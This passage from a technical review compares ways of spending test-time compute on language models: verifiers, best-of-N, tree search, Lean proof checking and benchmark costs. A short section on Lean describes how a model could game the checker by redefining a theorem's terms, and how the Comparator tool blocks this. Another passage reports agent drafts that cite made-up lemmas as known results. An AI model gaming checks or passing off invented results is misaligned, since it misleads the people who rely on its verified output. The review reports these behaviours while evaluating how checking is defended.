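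The smaller losses are more informative because they come from ordinary choices. One check per candidate was nearly ideal on MATH-500, where extra judge calls don't help, but lost 2.6 points on GPQA. For SWE-bench patches, the right threshold depends on the number of attempts. With a single attempt, discarding low-scoring patches had cut success from 32.5% to 25.1%, so the planner used no verifier. It used a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

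The planner can choose well even with poor forecasts, because an error that affects every option equally doesn't change their order. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, but its choices were only 0.5 points worse than the best. It does need the right kind of model of the verifier's errors. A version that assumed the same error rates on every software issue chose too strict a threshold for 16 attempts and lost 2.4 points on average. The pilot also needs problems that have known answers and resemble the ones the system will face, which may be the hardest requirement to meet.

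### Stopping at the first acceptance

A system that returns a random accepted candidate can stop sampling at the first acceptance, because more samples don't help. Iyengar simulated this rule on CodeContests with the public tests as the verifier. With a fixed budget for each problem, the rule reached about the same success rate with 5–25% less compute, and the reduction was largest at the largest budgets.

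Using the saved compute on problems that were still unsolved raised success by an average of 0.56 points over the original plan, about as much as choosing the best fixed plan in hindsight. The gain is small because most of these problems are never solved by any of the models, so more attempts don't help. The rule doesn't transfer directly to voting or best-of-N, where later candidates can still change the answer.

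### Cheaper verifiers

The other way to ease the trade-off is to reduce the computation each check takes. Weaver, which combines 33 verifiers by estimating their accuracy, is a natural target because it runs all of them on every candidate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single model with about 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined scores, and it kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance on GPQA. Reading an answer with this model takes about 0.57% as much arithmetic as writing one with the 70-billion-parameter generator, the same as the ratio of the two models' sizes.

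For 100 answers to one question, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 35.35 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations) for the full set of verifiers and 1.01 for the small model, which is 97% less. They also give the saving as 99.97%, which fits those totals only if the smaller one includes work other than checking. Someone still has to run the full set once to produce the training scores. They trained the small model on 80% of the benchmark and tested it on the rest, so its accuracy on a new kind of question might be lower. It can also only be as good as the scores it copies, which Iyengar found unreliable on GPQA.

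A text-based verifier also repeats work, because it processes a solution the generator has already processed. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) avoids this by using the generator's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each token. Its verifier takes the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step and passes the sequence through a small network with about 2 million parameters. Li and Zhu trained the verifier on 64 sampled solutions per problem, labelled by final answer.

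With eight candidates per problem, the small network that reads hidden states matched or beat a 55-million-parameter verifier that reads text in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and benchmark. It used roughly 100,000 times fewer FLOPs than a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and nearly matched it on GSM8K, but the larger model did better on harder benchmarks, especially AIME. A verifier's input seems to matter more than its size. On GSM8K, a similarly small verifier that read only the text picked a right answer 82.2% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the one that read hidden states.

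The saving matters most when the generator is small or the system checks very often, as in tree search. With a large generator, the reward model accounts for only a small share of the compute. Reducing the compute needed for scoring still leaves most of the selection problem unsolved. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, Li and Zhu's verifier chose a correct answer 56.8% of the time, while coverage was 87.1%. The verifier also needs access to the generator's internals, so it can't work with a model available only through a company's servers, and each new generator needs a newly trained verifier.

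### Scoring the candidates together

Most verifiers score each candidate separately, without using information from the others. A language model can read all the candidates and pick the best, but *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such method takes about 130 seconds for 16 candidates. The paper's verifier, a single network layer that reads the hidden states of all the final answers together, takes 0.006 seconds. It can compare each answer with the others in the pool, with those that match it, or only with itself, and it learns how much weight to give each comparison. On maths benchmarks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, it improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% over strong baselines.

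Scoring this fast also lets a system stop partway through generation. Whenever one of the parallel solutions reaches the word "Wait", the program copies it, prompts the copy for a final answer and scores that answer. The system stops and returns the first answer whose score passes a set threshold. Kim and colleagues report that this method reached the same peak accuracy as their baseline verifiers in less than half the time. Choosing the threshold takes some care, because a long generation produces many intermediate answers, and each is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

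### Checking parts of an answer

For some questions, no verifier can judge a whole answer reliably, but a system can check individual claims in it. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about medical images, where a candidate answer might name the type of scan, the organ and a finding. Several candidates often make or deny the same claim, so one check can count for some and against others.

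In the ideal case, checking individual claims takes far fewer checks than checking whole candidates. Suppose the right answer depends on six yes-or-no claims and the pool contains all 64 combinations. Six checks, one per claim, identify the right candidate. Checking whole candidates one at a time takes about 60 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. In general, the number of claim checks grows with the logarithm of the pool size rather than in proportion to it.

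Checking a claim doesn't help choose between the leading candidates if they all agree on it, so Zhang and colleagues estimate how likely each check is to change the final choice and run the most useful ones for the compute they take. They tested the method on four sets of medical image questions, using a 30-billion-parameter model to generate 16 candidates per question and a 235-billion-parameter model to check them. It improved the choice in some cases where the checks were reliable and separated the leading candidates, but not everywhere. Depending on the benchmark, between 18% and 39% of the questions had no right answer among the 16 candidates, so no check could have led to a right choice on them.

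## Why tree search often does no better than independent samples

Best-of-N runs the verifier only on finished answers, so it doesn't discard any candidate early. Tree search runs the verifier after every step to decide which partial answers to continue. Any of these decisions can discard a partial answer that would have led to the right answer, and beam search never goes back to it.

Small pruning errors compound quickly. If the right path through a ten-step answer has a 95% chance of surviving each pruning, it survives all ten with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. At 90% per step, that probability falls to about 35%. A 90% chance of surviving all ten requires about 99% per step.

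Whether keeping the right path 60% of the time is a poor result depends on how often the model gets each step right. In the earlier ten-step problem, it gets each step right half the time, so eight independent answers include a right one only 0.8% of the time, and the search is a large improvement. But if the model gets each step right 95% of the time, a single answer is right 60% of the time, and eight answers almost always include a right one. Search can add almost nothing to that. The remaining task is to choose among finished answers, which best-of-N does with one round of scoring.

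The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes only one right path. When several partial answers in the beam are correct so far, the search can drop one and still reach a right answer.

### Twenty-three sets of maths problems

Cinquin and colleagues compared the methods on 23 problem sets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to AIME 2025. They used a 7-billion-parameter maths model from the Qwen2.5 family and its matching process reward model, which also has 7 billion parameters.

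| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, scored on the last step | 72.7 | 82 |
| Beam search, 4 kept, cumulative scores | 71.9 | 210 |
| Greedy search, best of 6 next steps | 71.6 | 56 |
| Majority voting over 8 answers | 71.4 | 82 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 | 652 |
| Coverage of the 8 answers | 79.8 | 82 |

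Across the 23 sets, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did not differ significantly from best-of-8, and they needed far more tokens to match it. Best-first search did far worse, largely because it often failed to finish an answer. Only greedy search used fewer tokens than best-of-8, and it scored about a point lower.

One outlier lowers the average for Monte Carlo tree search. On science and maths questions from the MMLU exam, the method scored 31.7%, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. This gap is so unlike the others that a quirk of the setup may explain it. Without those questions, the averages are 73.0% for Monte Carlo tree search and 72.6% for best-of-8.

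Search also looks better on the hardest sets. Monte Carlo tree search solved 7 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and 8 of the 30 in AIME 2024, while best-of-8 solved 4 and 5. The eight independent answers included a right one for only 6 and 7 problems, so the search found right answers that they had missed. These counts are too small to prove much, and the search used enough tokens, on average, to draw about 87 independent answers instead of eight.

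### What the step scores are worth

Cinquin and colleagues' three cases for what a score can mean lead to different predictions, so the results help to show which case applies.

If the reward model ranked next steps correctly, always taking the best-scored step would be optimal, and sampling more steps to choose from would help. In fact, greedy search over 20 next steps scored 71.2%, slightly less than over six. Cinquin and colleagues also built a greedy search that decides for itself when to stop sampling. It treats each new sample as having a fixed price $c$. If $m$ is the best score so far and $f$ is the score of the next sample, another sample is worth its price only while

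$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,f-m)\right] > c$$

The search uses the scores it has already seen to estimate how $f$ varies. Its best version scored 71.4%, significantly below best-of-8. Coverage was 79.8%, so the generator often produced correct answers that the reward model did not rank first.

Cinquin and colleagues conclude that their reward model lies somewhere between two cases. In the first, only the scores of finished answers are meaningful, so a method that ignores the scores of partial answers should do best. Monte Carlo tree search with rollouts ignores them, and it had the best average rank of the tree searches. In the second, the scores of partial answers are noisy but useful, so a method that tolerates one badly scored step should do well. Beam search with cumulative scores is such a method, and it had the highest average accuracy of the tree searches.

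The correlation between a partial answer's score and whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of an answer and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the score accounted for, about 25% near the end and 14% ten steps earlier. The correlation was higher on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the reward model's training data, than on the other datasets.

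Part of this decline would occur even with a perfect reward model, because ten steps before the end, the model has not yet written the steps that will decide the outcome. If every partial answer at some depth had a 50% chance of success, a perfect reward model would score them all the same, and a search could not choose between them. A method that prunes early therefore has less information than one that waits. The experiment covers only one generator and one reward model, but this part of the argument applies to others too.

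### How accurate the verifier has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, used a simulated verifier so that they could control its accuracy. The verifier had access to the correct output, but with a set probability it reversed its score from $s$ to $1-s$. The 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model wrote SQL database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for GSM8K. The paper compared three methods. The first ranked complete programs and returned the one with the highest score. The second, iterative correction, had the model revise its best program for up to ten rounds, guided by the verifier's scores. The third, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, built a program one clause or line at a time.

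Iterative correction usually beat ranking only when the verifier was perfect. Tree search did worse than both whenever the verifier's accuracy was 80% or less. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to outperform them. This threshold probably doesn't apply everywhere, since these programs are short and pruning errors can compound over more steps in longer answers.

Real verifiers mostly fell short of that accuracy. Given one right and one wrong query, the language models that Chen and colleagues tested scored the right one higher 45% to 77% of the time. Letting the verifier run the queries and see the results raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 67% to 90% on Spider and from 64% to 89% on Bird. Even with this verifier, tree search solved about the same share of questions as ranking, with 66.0% against 67.0% on Spider and 22.7% against 22.3% on Bird. On Bird, tree search took about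 263 seconds per question, while ranking took 18.

With a perfect verifier, tree search reached 76.2% on Spider, compared with 71.0% for ranking. This was the only significant gain for tree search in the study. On Bird, even a perfect verifier sometimes gave no guidance, because every completion tried early in a hard query was wrong. All the possible first steps then scored zero, so the choice among them was arbitrary.

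Chen and colleagues also looked at the 52 SQL questions that ranking got right and tree search got wrong when both used their strongest realistic verifier. In 29 of them, the verifier had scored a wrong program above a right one. In the other 23, the search had stopped before finding a right program. A wrong partial program with a high score was especially harmful because the search then explored little else.

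### Why a wider search can do worse

Widening a search seems a natural way to protect the right path, but it also gives wrong paths more chances to score well by luck. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model a single pruning with one right candidate and $n-1$ wrong ones. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the right candidate's quality is higher by $\Delta$. The best of the wrong candidates gets a lucky bonus of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. This bonus exceeds $\Delta$ when the number of candidates passes

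$$\hat n = 1+e^{\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

If the right candidate leads by two standard deviations, $\hat n$ is about 8, and if it leads by three, about 91. Dalal and colleagues' beam search gives each of $k$ paths $k$ continuations, so $n=k^2$ and the largest useful values of $k$ for these two leads are 2 and 9.

The formula for $\hat n$ is better read as a cautious estimate of when the right path starts to lose first place. They treat $\hat n$ as the point beyond which search is likely to do worse than a single sample, but that doesn't follow from the model. With one right candidate among 16, a random draw is right about 6% of the time. The top-scoring candidate is right more often than that, as long as the scoring noise has the same distribution for every candidate and right candidates have higher true quality.

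Dalal and colleagues tested beam widths of one to four with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. Scoring paths with a process reward model raised accuracy at width four by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points over a single sample. Scoring them by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the model that generated it, hardly changed one model's accuracy and lowered the other two by 3.9 and 5.4 points. Noise that affects all paths equally can't explain these losses, so perplexity probably favours some wrong paths consistently, perhaps because they are fluent and predictable.

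The reward-model gains are relative to answering once, so they don't show that beam search is better than independent samples.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison. It used a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model and the same reward model as Cinquin and colleagues, on two maths benchmarks and one each for science, common sense and logic. Beam search guided by step scores averaged 46.0% accuracy, below the 47.9% for a single sample. Weighted voting over 25 independent answers reached 59.4% with a quarter fewer tokens than beam search.

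Results differed sharply by subject, which the averages don't show. Beam search scored 77.4% on MATH, compared with 70.6% for a single sample. On the science questions, which are unlike the reward model's training data, beam search scored 44.8% and a single sample scored 56.0%. Outside MATH, widening the beam eventually lowered accuracy.

The beam often contained the right answer, and much of the loss came from failing to choose it. When Fadeeva and colleagues let the five surviving paths vote instead of returning the top-scored one, the average rose from 46.0% to 57.0%.

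A step score can also favor steps that make no progress. Restating the problem is correct, for example, so a reward model trained to judge correctness may score it highly. Fadeeva and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the chance that a partial answer ends correctly, using ten sampled continuations for each training example. Beam search guided by this model averaged 58.7% accuracy, and 60.7% with voting, slightly better than weighted voting over 25 answers and with fewer tokens.

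### When a bigger budget hurts Monte Carlo tree search

Ugadiarov and colleagues found that Monte Carlo tree search can get worse with more computation, even though it can return to neglected branches and so should be less vulnerable to early mistakes. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and ran a search modelled on AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines tree search with a learned value network. On GSM8K, accuracy was 56.0% at up to 2,000 tokens, 56.7% at 6,000 to 8,000, and 53.6% at 16,000 to 18,000.

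This happened because visits piled up on a few first steps, as described earlier. The search chooses its next step largely by visit count, so it tends to choose a branch that got more visits early, even if a rarely visited one is better.

Ugadiarov and colleagues modified the search by using sequential halving to spread the rounds more evenly and adding random noise to vary which first steps the search considers. Accuracy on GSM8K then rose with the budget, from 55.1% to 57.9% to 58.4%. In a separate test at one fixed setting, removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 points and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7. At the smallest budget, the modified search was slightly worse than the original, because an uneven spread does little harm when there are few rounds to distribute.

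Both versions beat best-of-32, which scored 53.4% with about 3,500 tokens. Even the searches limited to 2,000 tokens scored higher, so on this model search was a better use of tokens than independent sampling.

### Where search has won

Search beats independent sampling most clearly on the Game of 24. Ugadiarov and colleagues' repaired search solved 85.3% of the games at its largest budget, compared with 54.1% for best-of-32. Extra tokens explain little of this gap, since both versions of the search scored above 83% with 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, and best-of-32 used 2,500. The game suits search partly because a bad first equation often makes 24 unreachable. It also takes only three equations, so a correct path with a 95% chance of surviving each step has an 86% chance of surviving all three. However, best-of-32 chose its answer with the value network, while the search received the task's own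 reward whenever it reached a finished answer, so part of the 31-point gap may come from this better check rather than from the search.

In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, Qu (2026) found a large gain over independent sampling on 500 MATH problems, using a generator with only 1 billion parameters. Best-of-64 solved 42.4% of the problems, beam search 51.8%, and Qu's adaptive method 55.2%. The adaptive method averaged 44.8 verifier calls per problem, while the other two used 64.

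In Qu's system the model writes each step as a named operation with its inputs. A program can then discard malformed or contradictory steps before the verifier sees them. A small trained model ranks the remaining steps, and the verifier checks only the top few. Adding these parts one at a time gave the following results:

| Version | Verifier calls | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every proposed step | 64.0 | 45.0 |
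| Discard invalid steps first | 58.0 | 47.6 |
| Also rank steps and check a fixed number | 54.0 | 51.8 |
| Also vary the number of checks at each step | 44.8 | 55.2 |

Accuracy rose as the number of checks fell. One likely reason is that each wrong step checked is another chance for the verifier to accept a mistake. The last version runs more checks where the ranking scores are more spread out. Qu takes this spread as a sign of uncertainty, but it could equally mean that the best step is obvious. Qu also counts a check of one step the same as a check of a whole solution, so the call totals don't measure computation exactly.

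Search has a smaller advantage when methods are compared at equal token counts. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, tested every method with budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 generated tokens per problem. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three budgets.

| Accuracy (%) | Hardest MATH problems | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
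|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 42.7 | 4.8 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 39.0 | 6.7 |
| Budget-aware tree search | 43.4 | 8.7 |

The ordinary search scored six points below independent samples on MATH at 10,000 tokens but only two points below at 30,000. A search with a small budget may start new branches that it has no tokens left to finish. Miyamoto and colleagues' version multiplies the exploration bonus by the share of the budget that remains. It also increasingly favours deep nodes and discourages new branches as tokens run out.

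On AIME, the difference between 4.8% and 8.7% is about two of the 60 problems. The budgets also count only the generator's tokens, so they leave out the work of the reward model, which tree search runs after every step.

### Two methods from November 2026

Xu and colleagues' width-limited search, which can backtrack but caps the number of partial answers at each level, did better than best-of-N with all three generators they tried. Each cell in the table below gives the average accuracy over four benchmarks and the number of tokens generated per problem, in thousands.

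| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 54.3%, 15.1 | 30.7%, 39.3 | 38.8%, 36.4 |
| Beam search | 56.9%, 10.4 | 34.4%, 49.3 | 40.7%, 47.9 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 56.1%, 65.1 | 35.0%, 110.5 | 41.2%, 115.4 |
| Width-limited search | 62.4%, 21.3 | 38.4%, 32.9 | 45.7%, 29.7 |

These results are more favourable to search than those of Cinquin and colleagues, since even ordinary beam search beats best-of-16. The benchmarks are also harder on average, with single-sample accuracies between 25% and 40%, so search has more room to improve accuracy.

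Part of the advantage of width-limited search comes from how it chooses its answer. It stops when enough finished answers agree and returns the best-scored answer from the agreeing group, so it combines voting with scores. Best-of-16 uses scores alone, and combined rules usually beat it, as the earlier comparison of selection rules showed. With Qwen3-14B, a version of width-limited search without early stopping or prefix deletion scored 41.7% with 20,900 tokens. It still beat best-of-16 by 2.9 points and used about 40% fewer tokens, but that gain is less than half of the full method's.

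The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of search method. When Xu and colleagues replaced the trained reward model with Llama-3.1-8B judging its own work, best-of-16 fell from 54.3% to 40.2%, barely above the 39.6% for a single sample. Width-limited search still beat best-of-16, but it fell from 62.4% to 45.1%.

Fadeeva and colleagues' own method uses step scores without ranking paths against one another. For each next step, the generator proposes a continuation, and the program accepts it with probability

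$$w = (V \cdot Q)^{\alpha}$$

$V$ is the estimated chance that the step is correct, $Q$ is the estimated chance that the partial answer will end correctly, and $\alpha$ sets how strictly the program applies them. If the program rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, weighted towards the better ones. It builds five separate paths this way and chooses the final answer by a vote among their results.

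At $\alpha=10$, a step with $V=0.99$ and $Q=0.9$ has a 32% chance of acceptance, and one with $V=0.9$ and $Q=0.6$ has a 0.2% chance. An overrated step that passes this strict filter can affect only its own path, whereas in beam search its continuations can replace all the other paths.

The method averaged 63.1% over the five benchmarks using about 15,200 tokens, while weighted voting over 25 independent answers averaged 59.4% using about 14,800. Fadeeva and colleagues estimate that the method takes about 15% more arithmetic than weighted voting, and it also needs the second trained model. They chose $\alpha=10$ as the best of four values on the same benchmarks, which slightly inflates the method's average. With $\alpha=5$ it still averaged 61.9%.

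### How finely to check

A search can check its paths less often than after every step. This gives the verifier fewer chances to discard the right path, but the generator writes more text after each mistake before the verifier catches it. The table shows this trade-off for a ten-step answer. The step counts assume that the verifier makes no mistakes and that the system rewrites each stretch between checks until it is right. The survival column instead assumes that each check has a 5% chance of discarding the right path.

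| Check after every | Steps written if each is right 50% of the time | Steps written if each is right 95% of the time | Chance that the right path survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 20 | 10.5 | 60% |
| 2 steps | 40 | 11.1 | 77% |
| 5 steps | 320 | 12.9 | 90% |
| 10 steps | 10,240 | 16.7 | 95% |

On the easy problem, checking only the finished answer takes about six more steps than checking every step, but keeps the right path far more often. On the hard problem, checking only the finished answer takes 500 times as much text, so checking every step is better despite its errors.

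*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) compares beam search using step scores with best-of-N using whole-answer scores, on MATH with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On hard problems, beam search won by 2.6 points with four candidates and by 7.7 points with 32. On easy problems, best-of-N won by 2.6 points with four candidates and by 2.3 with 32. Krasniqi and colleagues conclude that step scores win on both kinds of problem once the budget is large, but their figures for easy problems contradict this. The effect of difficulty is more believable than that conclusion.

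Best-of-N can also use step scores, without pruning, once the answers are complete. This didn't help in Cinquin and colleagues' tests. Averaging the scores of all the steps gave 72.1%, compared with 72.7% for the last step's score alone. Taking the highest step score gave only 68.8%, since one good step is weak evidence that the rest of the answer is good.

### Do the results apply to long-reasoning models?

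Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters that write short solutions. Miyamoto and colleagues included Qwen3-32B but turned off its reasoning mode, because long reasoning would have used up much of the token budget.

Pruning errors compound over more steps in longer answers. If the right path has a 95% chance of surviving each of 100 steps, it survives them all only 0.6% of the time. A 90% chance overall requires a 99.9% chance at each step. Most steps in a long answer are also far from the end, where the scores are least informative. Cinquin and colleagues found that more than about 30 steps before the end, scores correlated only weakly with the outcome, even on the kinds of problem the reward model had trained on.

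In a long answer, a reasoning model can also go back and correct an error, so a path with a wrong step may still lead to a correct answer. A reward model that penalises the error would make the search drop that path. The reasoning model already does some of the error checking and backtracking that tree search leaves to an outside program.

On the other hand, a hopeless attempt takes more computation to finish when answers are long, so a search that abandons bad paths early can save more. Xu and colleagues designed width-limited search for long answers, and its gains of 7.7 and 6.9 points over best-of-16 with the two Qwen3 models are the best evidence here that search can still help. But the answers in that experiment were not very long. Best-of-16 used about 3,800 tokens per answer on AIME 2024, while Epoch AI allowed GPT-5 up to 100,000 tokens on a FrontierMath problem. None of the experiments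 in this section tested tree search on a reasoning model of GPT-5's class.

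## Problems where answers can be checked by machine

For some problems, a program can check a finished answer almost exactly. The proof checker Lean, barring rare bugs, accepts only valid proofs of the stated theorem. The false-positive rate $f$ is then zero, the precision ceiling is 100%, and the chance of success with $N$ samples becomes

$$S_N = 1-(1-tp)^N$$

If the checker also accepts every right answer, so that $t=1$, this becomes the formula for coverage. The system can return the first candidate that passes, and it will return a right answer whenever it has sampled one.

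An exact checker helps most when right answers are rare. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, the example verifier from the earlier sections, which accepts 10% of wrong answers, limits success to 0.9%. With an exact checker, the system generates 1,000 candidates on average to find a right answer, and checks each one once. If an attempt costs $c$ dollars and succeeds with probability $p$, a solution costs $c/p$ on average, nearly all of it for generation.

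### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file states a theorem and gives its proof as a list of commands called tactics. Lean tracks the remaining goals, and each tactic either proves a goal or replaces it with others. One sample proof in Brown and colleagues' prompts shows that $9/160\times100$, rounded down, is 5. One tactic turns this into the claim that the unrounded number is at least 5 and less than 6. A second splits this claim into two goals, and a third proves both by arithmetic (the number is 5.625), which completes the proof.

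Tactics can be complicated programs with bugs, so a small core program, the kernel, checks the formal proof that they produce. Lean has a tactic named `sorry` that closes any goal without proving it. Authors use it to mark gaps in a draft, so a checking system has to reject any finished proof that contains it.

A search that makes thousands of attempts also gives a model many chances to find a loophole in the checking. For example, a submission could redefine a term in the theorem so that the theorem becomes trivially true. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, prevents this. Comparator keeps a trusted copy of the statement and requires the submission to prove exactly that statement, without changing any definition it depends on. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and replays the whole proof through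 Lean's kernel.

Lean can still reject a correct answer. Brown and colleagues allowed ten seconds per tactic, so a valid proof with a slower step would have failed. False rejections raise the average compute per solution from $c/p$ to $c/(tp)$, but they don't lower the precision ceiling.

### Searching with a proof checker

Lean can check that every step so far in an unfinished proof is valid, but this does not show that the remaining goals are provable. A search over partial proofs therefore still needs to estimate which ones are promising.

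*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple agent and a more elaborate one, both built at Google DeepMind. In the simple agent, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work independently. Each drafts a proof, Lean tries to compile it, and the model uses the error messages to revise the draft.

The elaborate agent can also send a remaining goal to AlphaProof, a system trained to prove competition problems in Lean. AlphaProof returns a proof, a proof that the goal is false, or a failure message. If the goal is proved false, the agent can abandon the plan with certainty, which a reward model's score doesn't allow. The agent also keeps a shared pool of drafts. Lean only shows whether a draft passes or fails, so a cheaper model ranks the drafts by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The agent then uses a formula similar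 to the one in Monte Carlo tree search to choose which drafts to continue.

The elaborate agent solved 9 of 353 formal statements based on open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars. Some of the statements are parts or variants of a problem, and according to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine proofs unambiguously settle four problems.

The simple agent also solved all nine when Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it 100 times per problem. The elaborate agent cost two to five times less on two of the problems but was about half as cost-efficient on most of the others. AlphaProof running its own tree search and the simple agent with smaller models both solved none. The comparison favours the elaborate agent, because it had already solved all nine problems. The simple agent's success suggests that a strong generator with exact feedback can achieve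 most of the results without a guided search.

Learned scores were again unreliable for judging unfinished proofs. For a sample of problems that the elaborate agent had failed to solve, Tsoukalas and colleagues read the drafts that the ranking model rated highest. Many left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Others relied on lemmas that the agent had made up but described as known results. Lean could not accept these drafts as proofs because of the gaps.

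### SWE-bench Lite and the price of many attempts

For software, the automatic check is usually a set of tests. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 real GitHub issues, and one attempt is a whole session in which the model reads and edits a project's files. In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open-weight model, which solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, as reported earlier. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Today's models are far stronger, but the price comparison still shows how the trade-off works.

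| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total price | Price per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 | $0.64 |

Five cheap attempts per issue solved more issues than one expensive attempt, for less than a third of the price. At the same price per attempt, 250 attempts per issue cost $540 in total and solved about 79 more issues than five attempts did. Those extra issues cost about $6.70 each, 55 times as much as each of the 89 solved with five attempts.

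These scores count an issue as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests. Those tests come from the developers' real fix, so they don't exist yet when a deployed system works on a new issue. The system has only the project's existing tests, which usually missed the bug, and any tests that a model writes. The 56% therefore measures coverage, and selection accuracy would be lower.

The price comparison also depends on how well the selector works, because five attempts by the cheap model require selection and a single attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not. The selector would have to pick a working patch on 90% of the issues where one exists to match Claude's 26.7% solve rate, and on 81% to match GPT-4o. Picking at random would solve only about 15.9% of issues, the same rate as a single attempt by the cheap model.

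### Tests that give wrong verdicts

Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the benchmark's 300 issues (11.3%) had unstable tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with the same code. For 30 of the 34, the results varied even with the dataset's own reference fix. Two issues involve Python sets, whose elements have no fixed order. The reference fixes sort the elements, but some of the model's patches did not and passed only when the order happened to match.

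Repeated attempts give such tests more chances to pass a bad patch. Suppose 250 bad patches for an issue each pass one run in five. A single run would accept about 50 of them. For the affected issues, Brown and colleagues ran the tests 11 times and took the majority verdict. In this example, that would accept about three patches. They also recomputed the results without the 34 issues and found the same trend.

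The CodeContests tests have the opposite fault. They rejected known correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems. If only one in five correct programs produces the output a test expects, the system needs five times as many attempts. Such wrong rejections make the search more expensive, but wrong acceptances limit accuracy however much the operator spends, as in the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues.

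### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI applied exact checking to open research problems in a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. All had to be interesting and difficult enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and Comparator checks the result.

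Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models could run code and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but had no internet access. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, solved none.

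The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247. If the other 66 each reached the $300 limit, the whole run cost about $20,300, or roughly $10,000 per solved problem. An operator who didn't know which model would succeed and ran all five would have spent up to about $100,000 for the same two solutions.

The actual spending on GPT-6 Astra was higher. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the software calculated costs at another model's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that ran to the limit cost $545 to $572 each. With the extra money, the model also disproved a third conjecture, for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom leave this result out of the score. They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings.

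| Spending counted | Problems solved | Total | Per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run, $300 limit | 2 | about $20,300 | about $10,000 |
| Same run, actual spending | 3 | about $37,000 | about $12,000 |
| All attempts, including later ones | 5 | over $220,000 | over $44,000 |

The later attempts show why the price per solution rose. GPT-6 Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. On 56 of the others, it failed in all 172 attempts that ran to completion. If those 56 shared a single success rate, it would probably be below 2%. But their rates may differ, and about three failures per problem is weak evidence about any one problem, because a model that solves a problem half the time still has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row.

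By 29 October, people and AI systems had already solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's page of current results, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month.

Other projects have similar costs when failures are included. Tsoukalas and colleagues note that their figure of a few hundred dollars per solution leaves out the search for tractable problems. If each of their 353 searches had cost $300, the total would be about $106,000, or $12,000 per solved statement. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that the results in OpenAI's release cost $100 to $1,000 each. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total comes to about $1,000 to $11,000 per reported result.

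### Proofs in ordinary language

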